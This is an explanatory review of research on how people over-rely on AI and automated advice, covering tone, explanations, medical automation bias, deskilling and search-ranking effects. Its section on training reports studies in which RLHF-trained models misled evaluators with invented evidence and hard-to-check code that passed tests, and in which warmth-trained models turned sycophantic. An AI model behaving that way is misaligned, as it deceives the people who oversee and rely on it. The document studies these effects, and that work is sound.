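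Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources made them rely less on wrong answers and more on right ones, though the increase for right answers was smaller than with explanations. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that sources make an answer easier to check, while an explanation may make it feel complete without making it easier to evaluate. This agrees with Fok and Weld's theory, because a link can lead the reader to evidence that does not come from the system. Explanations and sources each made participants more confident in their final answers and less likely to ask a follow-up question.

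Sources do not always help people judge an answer. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on AI-assisted search in which participants rarely clicked on the links. If people treat a list of links as a sign of quality and never open them, links to irrelevant or non-existent pages will reassure them as much as links to real evidence.

Three of the 12 explanations that Theta gave for wrong answers contradicted themselves. For example, an explanation might state that Paris has hosted the Summer Olympics three times and Tokyo twice, but conclude that Tokyo has hosted them more often. Participants relied less on these answers than on wrong answers with a consistent explanation or no explanation. Contradictions are useful to novices because they can sometimes notice them without knowing the subject. But the other nine explanations contained none, so a consistent explanation is weak evidence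 that an answer is right. The contradictions arose naturally, so the questions with contradictory explanations may have differed from the rest in other ways.

### A friendly tone

In their experiment on checking, Yazan and colleagues also tested the effect of tone. They randomly assigned each participant to a neutral chatbot or a warm one. The warm chatbot gave the same answers but began with "Amazing question!", used emojis and emotional words, and ended with a cheerful offer to say more.

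When the chatbot was wrong, participants with the warm version had about twice the odds of agreeing with it (log-odds difference 0.72, p = 0.030). At that rate, someone who would accept half of the neutral chatbot's wrong answers would accept about two-thirds of the warm one's. The paper emphasises this effect on wrong answers, but the estimate for right answers was almost as large (0.66, p = 0.057). Warmth may make people agree more whether or not the chatbot is right.

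The evidence is fairly weak. The researchers found no statistically significant effect of warmth when they combined right and wrong answers, and no significant effect on accuracy or on whether people checked. Participants also rated the neutral chatbot as fairly warm, at 4.8 out of 7 compared with 5.7 for the warm one, so a colder chatbot might have produced a larger difference. Only seven participants mentioned tone when explaining how they decided what to trust. Four of them counted the friendliness against the chatbot, including one who complained that it was often wrong despite being so cheerful.

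### The label "AI"

*Trust and reliance on AI* (Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck, 2024) reports an experiment in which participants with money at stake received advice in an uncertain situation. Merely knowing that an AI had generated the advice led them to rely on it too much. They followed it even when it contradicted the available information and their own assessment, often to the detriment of themselves and third parties.

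This seems to conflict with the better-known finding that people distrust algorithms. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked participants to choose whether a statistical model or a human would make forecasts that affected their pay. One task was to forecast how well applicants would do in a business school programme. Participants who had seen the model's forecasts, including some wrong ones, were less willing to choose it than those who had not, even if they had seen it outperform the human.

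In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore found that people gave the same advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from other people. Participants made numerical estimates, such as a person's weight from a photograph or the future popularity of a song, and could revise them after receiving advice. The preference for algorithmic advice weakened when participants had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals with forecasting experience gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

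The two findings are compatible, because the experiments gave people different information. Aversion appears most clearly after people have seen an algorithm make mistakes, and appreciation when the algorithm seems plausible and they have no record of its errors. People are also less inclined to follow an algorithm when they are confident in their own judgment. Those who cannot check an answer usually have little confidence in their own view and seldom find out that a particular answer was wrong, so one would expect them to lean towards appreciation. However, news reports about AI mistakes can make people suspicious even if they have not experienced any themselves. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, 31 of the 199 participants volunteered that they distrusted chatbots by default, compared with 19 who trusted them by default.

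### Experience and self-confidence

A little experience with AI may increase over-reliance. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft and could change their answers after advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little more were the most prone to automation bias, and the tendency levelled off among people with the most knowledge. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with limited skill overestimate how much they know. Task difficulty and participants' confidence also affected whether they changed their answers.

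If this pattern holds generally, a short introduction to AI tools could make some people more reliant on them without making them better at spotting mistakes. But the pattern comes from comparing people who already differed in experience, so it doesn't show how teaching would affect them.

Yazan and colleagues asked participants how well they understood a set of terms about AI. Those who reported better understanding were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong. These participants did not check more often, so they may have been better at weighing what they found.

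Knowledge of the subject should help more, but people are poor judges of how much they know. Steyvers and colleagues compared participants who rated their own expertise in a topic above 50% with those who rated it below. The first group scored 60% at telling GPT-3.5's correct answers from its incorrect ones and the second scored 58%, and the researchers found no evidence of a real difference. Few participants had much expertise, so the result does not show that expertise is useless, but it does mean that a person's feeling of knowing enough to judge an answer is another cue to treat with caution.

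### How training can strengthen misleading cues

Training can make cues less informative. Many developers use *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people compare or rate a model's answers and the model is then trained to give more of the kinds of answers they prefer. This rewards accuracy when the raters can check the answers, but otherwise they have to rely on the same cues as any other reader, and training then rewards those cues whether or not the answer is right.

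Suppose a model is right 70% of the time, and 80% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones come with a detailed, confident explanation. A reader who sees such an explanation can raise her estimate that the answer is right from 70% to 79%. Now suppose training adds this kind of explanation to 95% of both its right and its wrong answers, without making the model more accurate. The explanation is no longer evidence that an answer is right, so her estimate should stay at 70%. If she still raises it to 79%, she will be overconfident about nearly every answer.

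Steyvers and colleagues suggest that RLHF may be one reason LLM explanations sound more certain than the models' internal confidence warrants, because raters tend to prefer long and detailed answers. They also suggest that once an LLM has stated an answer, the most likely continuation may be text that supports it, which could produce overconfident explanations even without human ratings. Their experiments don't distinguish between these hypotheses.

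Wen and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of RLHF more directly in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They compared models before and after this training on answering questions about long passages and writing programs. People had three to ten minutes to judge whether each output was correct, and the researchers compared these judgments with the known answers. After training, people approved more of the outputs, but the outputs were not correct more often. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading task and 18.3 points on the programming task.

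Nobody had asked the models to deceive anyone. On the reading task, the trained models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and with arguments that were consistent but false. On the programming task, they wrote programs that were harder to read and made fewer of the mistakes people usually look for. Some of the faulty programs passed every test the evaluators had written. These changes make answers harder to check and remove some of the signs of error that readers could have used instead of checking. The time limits were short, and people with longer to check might have caught more of the errors, but many users spend much less than three minutes on an answer.

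In *Training Language Models to Be Warm and Empathetic Makes Them Less Reliable and More Sycophantic*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five models to give warmer answers, then tested them on factual and medical questions, among others. Error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, and the warmer models were more likely to agree with a user's false beliefs, especially when the user expressed sadness. They trained the models on examples of warm answers rather than ratings from people, so the experiment does not show that RLHF has this effect. It does suggest that making a chatbot friendlier may also make it less accurate, and if Yazan and colleagues are right about tone, users will agree with it more.

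## What happens to decisions when the advice is wrong

To study wrong advice, researchers usually choose cases whose answers they already know, prepare advice that is right for most of the cases and wrong for the rest, and record what people decide. They are measuring the share of wrong advice that people reject, which is *d* in the accuracy formula given earlier.

The measured effect of wrong advice depends on what it is compared with. Suppose people are right 60% of the time without advice, 80% with right advice and 40% with wrong advice. Wrong advice then lowers their accuracy by 20 points compared with no advice and by 40 points compared with right advice. Half of that 40-point gap comes from the benefit of right advice. Some of the best-known studies compare wrong advice only with right advice.

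### The flight-task experiment

Later studies followed the pattern of a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, in which 80 students watched gauges and a map during a flight task. Half had an automated aid and half had only the instruments. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), students with the aid followed about 65% of the prompts that contradicted the instruments. They also missed about 41% of the events that the aid failed to flag. Students without the aid missed only 3% of the same events, so these were evidently easy to notice for anyone watching the instruments.

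The aid nevertheless improved the students' overall results. Skitka's report to NASA gives most of the averages below, and the rest follow by subtraction:

| Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 events on which the aid stayed silent | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 events on which the aid gave a wrong prompt | 2.1 | 6.0 |
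| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses than those without it when the aid was right, and about six fewer when it was wrong. The aid was wrong on 12 events in 100. If it had been wrong on about 20 and students had behaved the same way, it would have given them no overall benefit.

On average, the students underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that about 82% of its prompts were correct when 94% were. Those who thought it gave more wrong prompts made fewer errors. But the average student still followed about four of the six wrong prompts, so people can over-rely on a system even while they underestimate it.

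Professional pilots made similar errors in a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. When a warning system falsely announced an engine fire, nearly all of them shut down the engine without checking further, although the experimenters had reminded them beforehand that five other indicators could confirm a fire. In a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that it would be safer to leave the engine running.

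### Radiologists reading scans

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms (X-ray images of the breast), a task that needs years of training. The radiologists rated each image on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. With each image they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated the product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish the system's credibility, then made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

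| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the system's suggestions were right, the three groups of radiologists, who differed in experience, did almost equally well. Experience made a large difference only when the suggestions were wrong, and even the most experienced group then rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly. A hospital that looked only at cases where the system was right could not tell which of its radiologists would notice a mistake.

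The radiologists had a suggestion for every image, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have done alone, and some of the gap may come from the right suggestions helping them. A wrong rating may also make no difference to the patient if the doctor would take the same next step either way. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee radiologists, allows for this by grouping the ratings into benign, intermediate and malignant before scoring them. It counts any response that matches the AI's wrong suggestion as automation bias, which would include mistakes the trainees would have made without the AI.

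In a smaller experiment, reported in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for aneurysms (weak, bulging spots in an artery) on 20 brain scans, with and without AI markings. Among the scans the AI had wrongly marked, inexperienced readers called 63.3% unremarkable without the markings but only 23.3% with them. The share fell from 60.0% to 46.7% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% for very experienced readers.

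Each of these percentages comes from only 30 readings, so the lack of any change among the most experienced readers may be partly due to chance. A marked spot may also be easier to check than a rating for a whole image, because the reader knows exactly where to look. That seems to have done little to help the inexperienced readers. One of the false markings was on an infundibulum, a harmless widening of an artery, which readers can dismiss only if they know what one looks like.

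Taib and colleagues (2026) studied omission errors, in which people miss a problem that the automated system failed to flag. They recorded the eye movements of ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service as they examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* adds that readers fixed their eyes on these images less often and for less time when they had the AI. Comparing readers' results with and without AI gives better evidence of harm than comparing their results after wrong and right advice. However, the sample was small, and the researchers deliberately included an unusually high number of AI errors.

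*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, cites an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, which the researchers attributed to an AI system in some cases and to a human expert in others. The advice lowered the physicians' accuracy by a similar amount either way. Part of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be people's ordinary tendency to follow advice when they are unsure.

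### Physicians trained to use AI

The radiologists saw a rating or a mark on an image, without the written explanation that an LLM can add. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025; published in *NEJM AI* in 2026) tested what happens when an LLM's diagnosis is wrong. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to write instructions for them and how to evaluate their output critically.

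The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, alongside their usual reference works. Half received the model's recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three other physicians scored each answer without knowing which group it came from. They assessed the diagnoses it considered, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps it proposed.

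Physicians who received unchanged recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those whose recommendations contained planted errors scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. The first group chose the right diagnosis in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second.

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation because they include three cases in which both groups received the same advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the difference on the other three would have been about twice the average. The averages also include physicians who never looked at the advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT.

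The physicians in the trial were still open to planted errors after 20 hours of instruction, including instruction in critical evaluation. The trial doesn't show that training does not work, as is sometimes claimed, because every participant had taken the course and untrained physicians might have done even worse. It also had no group without AI, so it doesn't show how much worse the physicians did than they would have on their own. Members of the same team have since run a trial of a nudge intended to make physicians more careful.

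A few studies compare decisions made with correct advice, incorrect advice and no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education by Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), cites a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals. Correct AI support greatly improved their diagnoses, while incorrect recommendations made them significantly less accurate than they were without AI.

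### Wrong answers to simple puzzles

Doctors may reasonably doubt themselves on hard cases, but *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) used questions that need almost no special knowledge. It adapted the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions suggest an answer that feels obvious but is wrong. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five, which anyone can check by adding five cents to $1.05.

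Some of the 1,372 participants in the three experiments could ask an AI assistant, which the researchers had secretly set up to answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly. In the first experiment, participants with access to the assistant were 25 percentage points more accurate than those without it when it was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'* reports that participants accepted wrong AI answers 80% of the time.

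If these effects stayed the same, the assistant would improve people's average score as long as it was right more than about 38% of the time. By the same reasoning, the aid in the flight task would have to be right more than about 80% of the time. The difference is mostly due to how well people did alone. Students without an aid responded correctly to 84% of events, so wrong advice could lower their scores much further than those of people struggling with trick questions.

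Shaw and Nave call the uncritical adoption of AI answers "cognitive surrender". Psychologists often divide thinking into a fast, intuitive System 1 and a slow, deliberate System 2, and they propose AI as a System 3 outside the brain. Wharton Executive Education (2026), part of the business school where both researchers work, describes System 3 as influencing today's decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do. That is a broad claim to base on short puzzles. The results also fit an older, simpler explanation, that people skip checks they don't expect to need. Many of these participants showed what Jovchevski and colleagues call the weak form of automation bias, because checking would have taken seconds.

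Paying people for each right answer and giving them feedback improved their results but didn't remove the effect of wrong AI answers. The effect also persisted under time pressure, which made people less accurate overall. Participants who used the assistant were more confident in their answers, even when it had misled them. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026) reports something similar among clinicians, who diagnosed 62.5% of cases correctly when a support system was right and 40.0% when it was wrong. Their confidence didn't vary with whether the system was right. They were somewhat more confident overall with the system than without it, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.058).

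### From planted errors to everyday use

Planted-error experiments measure what share of wrong recommendations people accept. The number of bad decisions in practice also depends on how often the real system is wrong. If people accept 80% of wrong advice, a system that is wrong 30% of the time leads them into error in 24% of cases, and one that is wrong 1% of the time does so in 0.8% of cases.

The researchers chose high error rates to get enough errors to analyse. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the later suggestions wrong, which Sánchez describes as far above the rate of systems in clinical use, and Qazi and colleagues planted errors in half of one group's cases. The measured acceptance rates may not apply to systems that make fewer errors, because people may become suspicious when they meet an error in every third case but stop looking after months without noticing one. The experiments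 could therefore understate how readily people accept a rare error.

Some real systems are also much worse than their users realise. Hundreds of American hospitals deployed the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Sánchez points out that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, so they cannot judge how accurate the system is across a whole population.

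Planted errors may also differ from the errors a system would make. A wrong diagnosis written by a researcher can be more or less obvious than a natural mistake, and a real system may fail mainly on unusual cases, where its users are also weakest. The models are also older than the ones in use now. GPT-4o came out in 2024, and later models are considerably more accurate on medical questions. That should make wrong advice less frequent, but it doesn't show whether a physician would notice the remaining errors, which may be the hardest to spot.

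Finally, a wrong answer in an experiment harms nobody. In a hospital, a second reader or a later test may catch the mistake, though busy staff may also check less carefully than volunteers who know they are being studied. Researchers therefore have to follow patients to find out whether they are better or worse off. MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening, followed about 106,000 women. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard method, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds, which can mean that screening missed something, were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 compared with 1.76).

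MASAI is consistent with the finding of Dratsch and colleagues. Radiologists who are very likely to accept a wrong suggestion can still find more cancers overall if the system is right often enough. The trial covered one AI system in one national programme, so other systems might do worse, and it did not measure deaths from breast cancer. But it provides evidence about the balance of benefit and harm, which experiments with planted errors cannot do.

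### Whether a person and a system do better together

Organisations often keep a person in charge of an AI system in the hope that each will catch the other's mistakes. If this works, the two together should do better than either alone. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested this by combining the results of 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone.

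Adding the AI tended to improve people's results on tasks where people were better than the AI, but adding people tended to worsen the AI's results where the AI was better. People and AI together also did worse on tasks that involved making a decision than on those that involved creating something, such as a text or an image. The experiments appeared between 2020 and mid-2023, so few of them involved modern chatbots.

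These patterns fit the earlier arithmetic on deference. They suggest that a novice, who is usually less accurate than the system, will probably make better decisions with its help but may make its results less accurate if she tries to supervise it. Organisations may still need her to take responsibility or to handle cases outside the system's range, and average accuracy would not measure either.

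In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six difficult cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 as well as conventional resources, and half had only the conventional ones. The researchers scored the physicians' reasoning as well as their final diagnoses. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

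If the physicians had copied GPT-4's answers, they might have scored far higher. Their problem seems to have been closer to under-reliance than over-reliance, but the trial didn't record why they failed to benefit. They may have asked poor questions, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. The comparison also favoured GPT-4, because the researchers had refined their instructions to it over several attempts, while the physicians wrote their own. More than half of the physicians used such tools less than once a month or had never used one. GPT-4's score comes from three runs through the six cases, and its lead over the physicians without AI could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 30 points.

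Sánchez suggests that ease of checking may explain why AI helps doctors find cancers but did not help them reason through whole cases. A doctor can check a marked spot on an image by looking at it, but checking a proposed diagnosis for a complicated patient takes much the same reasoning as reaching one. This agrees with the maze experiments, in which explanations helped only when they made checking much easier than doing the task. No trial has tested this idea directly in medicine, and the studies of cancer detection and whole-case reasoning also used different AI systems and measures of success.

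### Losing a skill, or never gaining it

The experiments so far treat a person's ability to check as fixed. But if people practise a task less because a system does it for them, they may gradually become worse at noticing the system's mistakes. Bainbridge expected this to happen to plant operators. Liu and colleagues distinguish deskilling, in which a practitioner loses an ability, from "never-skilling", in which a beginner doesn't develop it. A medical student who always asks an LLM for the possible causes of breathlessness may never learn to tell heart problems from lung problems.

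The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera. One aim is to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In one randomised trial, doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients when an AI system highlighted possible growths on the screen, compared with 40.4% without it.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors who had become used to AI performed without it. They compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland did without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and in the three months after. According to Sánchez, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%). Chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 points).

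The researchers did not assign some doctors to use AI and others to go without, so a change in the patients, the season or the centres' routines might account for some of the drop. The association remained after they adjusted for some differences, but they could adjust only for what they had measured. The study also covers only a few months in one country, and nobody knows whether the effect would grow, stay the same or disappear.

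Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They may have become used to waiting for a prompt and searched less actively without one, much as Taib's readers spent less time looking at images that the AI had not marked. Such a habit might be easier to reverse than a loss of ability. The study did not measure how well doctors notice the AI's mistakes, but they would need to be able to find growths without help to notice one that the AI had missed.

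In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, published by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete a short exercise with a software library that none of them knew. Half, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant. Afterwards everyone took a quiz on the library without AI. The group with the assistant averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The assistant did not make people significantly faster, so on average they gave up some learning for little gain in time.

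The gap was largest on questions about debugging, or finding and fixing errors in a program. Programmers need this skill to check code that an AI system has written, so the result bears more directly on verification than the colonoscopy study does. Random assignment also makes it stronger evidence of a causal effect. But the exercise was short and the quiz followed immediately, so the result does not show whether the gap would persist among people who went on using the library for months.

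Some participants learned well with the assistant. Those who asked it to explain the code, or who asked it conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves, tended to score higher than those who had it do the whole task. But participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked for explanations may already have been more eager to learn.

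## Ranked and selected lists, and the omissions a reader cannot see

In most of the experiments so far, the wrong advice was a single answer, such as a diagnosis. A reading list can mislead even if every paper on it is good, because its worst fault may be leaving out a paper. The breast-screening readers in Taib's experiment often overlooked cancers that the AI had not marked, but they could see the whole image, whereas a student who asks for twenty papers sees only those twenty.

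### Precision and recall

Suppose a topic has 100 relevant papers, and a tool lists 20 papers, of which 19 are relevant. The list's precision, the share of its papers that are relevant, is 0.95. Its recall, the share of all relevant papers that it includes, is 0.19. A student can work out the precision by opening all 20 papers, but she can't work out the recall without knowing how many relevant papers exist. She would see the same 19 relevant papers if the topic had 25 of them or 2,000.

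Low recall is not always a fault. A list of 20 cannot have a recall above 0.20 on this topic, and a newcomer doesn't want to read all 100 relevant papers. The tool could list 200 papers that include 90 of the relevant ones, which would raise recall to 0.90, but precision would fall to 0.45 and the student would have 110 irrelevant papers to discard. Someone writing a systematic review, which is meant to cover every relevant study, might accept that, but the student probably wouldn't. It matters more to her which papers are missing than how many.

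Precision and recall don't measure this, because both count every relevant paper equally. Suppose five of the 100 papers report failed attempts to repeat the field's main finding. Even if the 19 relevant papers on the list were a random draw from the 100, about one list in three would include none of the five. A tool that favours well-known papers might leave them out more often. Precision and recall would be the same whether or not the list included any of the five, but a student whose list had none would not learn from it that the finding is in doubt.

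Researchers can measure a tool's recall only on a topic for which someone has already collected the relevant papers, and they have done this for some AI search tools. A reader with an ordinary question has no such collection, so she can at best estimate what her list missed.

### The chance that anyone looks

A long ranked list may contain the paper a reader needs, but if it is in fortieth place, few readers will ever see it. Researchers who study search engines often describe this with the *examination model*, which splits the chance of a click into two parts:

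chance of a click = chance that the reader looks at that rank × chance that the item appeals to her once she sees it

Suppose 90% of readers look at the first paper in a list and 30% look at the fifth. If the first paper appeals to 40% of those who see it, 36% of all readers will click on it. If the fifth paper is better and appeals to 60% of those who see it, only 18% of all readers will click on it. *Position bias* is the advantage an item gets from its place in the list rather than its content. A list that stops after 20 items is the extreme case, because no reader sees the twenty-first.

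Clicks fall steeply with rank. *Positional Effects on Citation and Readership in arXiv* (Haque and Ginsparg, 2009) cites an analysis of search logs in which the chance of a click was inversely proportional to the rank raised to the power of 1.63. At that rate, the tenth result gets about 2% as many clicks as the first. But search engines are designed to put the best results first, so this figure mixes the effect of position with the effect of quality. To separate the two, researchers have to show the same item at different ranks, or find items whose rank had little to do with their quality.

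### Reordered search results

Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues (2007), in *In Google we trust*, tracked college students' eyes during ten search tasks. One group saw Google's results in their original order, another saw the first two swapped, and a third saw all ten in reverse. Five people outside the experiment judged how relevant the results were. The students strongly favoured links near the top, even when the descriptions of those links were less relevant. Those who saw worse rankings examined the results more closely, but this did not fully make up for the bad order. Guan and Cutrell (2007), in *An eye tracking study of the effect of target rank*, found that when the right result was low on the page, people searched for longer and found it less often, especially when they were looking for information rather than a particular website.

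Pan and colleagues concluded that the students trusted Google's ranking more than their own judgement. But *Trustworthiness Evaluations of Search Results* (2023) points out that earlier studies linking rank to clicks had not directly tested whether trust was the reason. Someone who reads from the top and stops at the first acceptable result will mostly click on high links, whether or not she trusts the ranking. A warning about the ranking might help a reader who trusts it too much, but it would do less for one who is in a hurry.

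Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski, in *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, repeated the experiment with 25 students in Germany. Google's top result received about 80% of first clicks in its usual place, about 55% in second place and about 50% in last place. In the normal order, nobody clicked first on any of the bottom five results. When the researchers reversed the order, those five moved to the top and each received up to 10% of first clicks.

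The students with the swapped list looked at the first two results about equally often, yet the result Google ranked first still lost 25 points when it was shown second. This doesn't fit well with the simplest version of the examination model, in which an item's appeal doesn't depend on its rank. People may think better of a result because it is first. But these are averages, and some students may have clicked on the first result before they looked at the second.

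The replication differed from the original in one respect. Position was a better predictor than relevance of where students looked, but relevance was a better predictor of what they clicked on. Schultheiß and colleagues suggest that people may have become better at searching, or that their participants, many of whom studied library and information management, had learned to search well. The evidence for either explanation is weak because each group had only about eight students. The students also rated the relevance of the results after each task, so they may have given higher ratings to the ones they had already chosen.

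The tasks were also fairly easy to check. A student looking for the homepage of Hamburg's zoo knows when she has found it, so she has a reason to keep scrolling if the first nine results are wrong. If she were looking for the most important papers in a new field, she might never recognise that the list was in the wrong order.

### Rankings and opinions

Epstein and Robertson (2015), in *The Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME) and Its Possible Impact on the Outcomes of Elections*, tested whether the order of search results can change what people think. They ran five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. Participants read a short introduction to the candidates, said whom they would vote for, used an imitation search engine, and then stated their preference again. All the groups could open the same pages, but the researchers randomly assigned some participants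 to see the pages that favoured one candidate first. Differences in the quality of the pages therefore cannot explain why the groups ended up with different views.

Epstein and Robertson reported that biased rankings could shift the preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more, and Epstein has said that the figure reaches 80% in some demographic groups. Zweig argues in *Watching the watchers* that these numbers greatly exaggerate the effect. In the first experiment, 34 people saw a ranking that favoured candidate A, whose support among them rose from 8 to 22. Another 34 saw a ranking that favoured candidate B, whose support rose from 23 to 24. The researchers added the two gains and divided the total by the number of people who had supported the favoured candidates at the start, which gives 15 out of 31, or 48%. But a real ranking can favour only one candidate at a time, and a gain of 15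 among the 68 people in the two groups is 22%.

The measure becomes stranger with three candidates, and comes to 110% in a made-up example from Zweig. The experiment in India had three candidates and took place just before a real election. The effect was 10.6% by the researchers' measure, but each favoured candidate gained only 2 to 4% of the people in the relevant group. The researchers reached 20% by leaving out people who had turned away from the favoured candidate, assuming that a search engine could identify them and not show them the biased order. The 80% came from one of many subgroups, and researchers who look at enough small subgroups are likely to find a large effect in one of them by chance.

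Zweig accepts that the order of results had some effect, and a shift of 2% can decide a close election. Brookings' *Can search results swing an election?* raises two further doubts about applying the findings to a whole electorate. Not all voters use search engines to learn about candidates, and the effect may not be equally strong for all undecided voters.

Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, repeated the design with three topics unrelated to elections: whether AI is useful or dangerous, whether fracking is useful or dangerous, and whether people are born gay. The 1,137 participants had no strong views and could search for up to 15 minutes. The number of people supporting the favoured view rose by 25.0%, 30.9% and 17.8% respectively. These increases are again relative to the number who held that view at the start. On AI,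 that number rose from 124 to 155 out of 246 people, a net change of about 13% of participants. Epstein led both studies, so the second is not an independent replication.

Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021), in *This Is Not What We Ordered*, tested the explanation independently. They gave people with mild opinions on debated topics results that were balanced overall but listed in a more or less biased order. People's attitudes did not change more when the order was more biased. An exploratory analysis suggested that people moved towards whichever view was more common among the pages they had opened.

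The two sets of results may be compatible. Epstein's participants had 30 pages spread over five screens, so anyone who started at the top and stopped early would have read mostly one side. Order may influence opinions mainly by determining what people read. If so, a list that leaves out one side entirely should have at least as strong an effect.

Epstein's group has another possible explanation for why search rankings seem to affect people more than other lists do. According to *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)* (2025), most searches are for simple facts, such as the capital of Kentucky, and the top result is almost always right. People therefore learn to trust the top results, and keep trusting them when they ask open-ended questions, such as which brand of guitar is best.

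### The order of arXiv's daily list

Researchers can judge the papers in their own field, so the order of a list might affect them less. A good test comes from arXiv, a website where physicists and others post papers, often before a journal has published them. Every weekday it announces the new papers in each field, roughly in order of arrival. The astrophysics announcements averaged about 30 papers in the period that Haque and Ginsparg studied. Each entry included the full abstract, so readers saw about two papers before they had to scroll. A paper kept its position for only a day, because arXiv's archive does not record where it appeared in the announcement.

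Dietrich found in 2008 that astrophysics papers in first place on the daily list received about 90 citations on average, compared with about 45 for papers in tenth to fortieth place. Some authors were trying to be first. Papers that arrived just after the 4 p.m. deadline went to the top of the next day's list, and in astrophysics at least five times as many papers arrived in the first ten minutes after the deadline as in almost any other ten minutes of the day. If authors made this effort mainly for their best work, those papers might have received more citations wherever they appeared on the list.

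Haque and Ginsparg used the submission times to separate the two explanations. They took 23,165 astrophysics papers from 2002 to 2004 and treated those submitted in the first ten minutes as attempts to be first. They treated papers submitted more than 30 minutes after the deadline as indifferent to position, and left out the ones in between. Some of the indifferent papers reached the top anyway, because few authors had submitted early that day or because an administrator had removed an earlier paper. They did the same for two fields of theoretical particle physics, with a single cut-off at 20 minutes. The table shows how much higher the median was for papers in first place than for papers lower down:

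| Field | Citations, all papers in first place | Citations, papers there by accident | Early downloads, papers there by accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astrophysics | 83% higher | 44% higher | 53% higher |
| Particle physics, more mathematical theory | 50% higher | 38% higher | 44% higher |
| Particle physics, theory closer to experiment | 100% higher | 71% higher | 46% higher |

Authors who aimed for the top were, on the whole, good judges of their own work. Their papers in astrophysics had a median of 20 citations, compared with 9 for the indifferent group. But papers that were first by accident were also cited more than papers lower down, so a single day at the top seems to have affected citations for years. Haque and Ginsparg suggest that extra readers led to a few early citations, which brought more readers and more citations.

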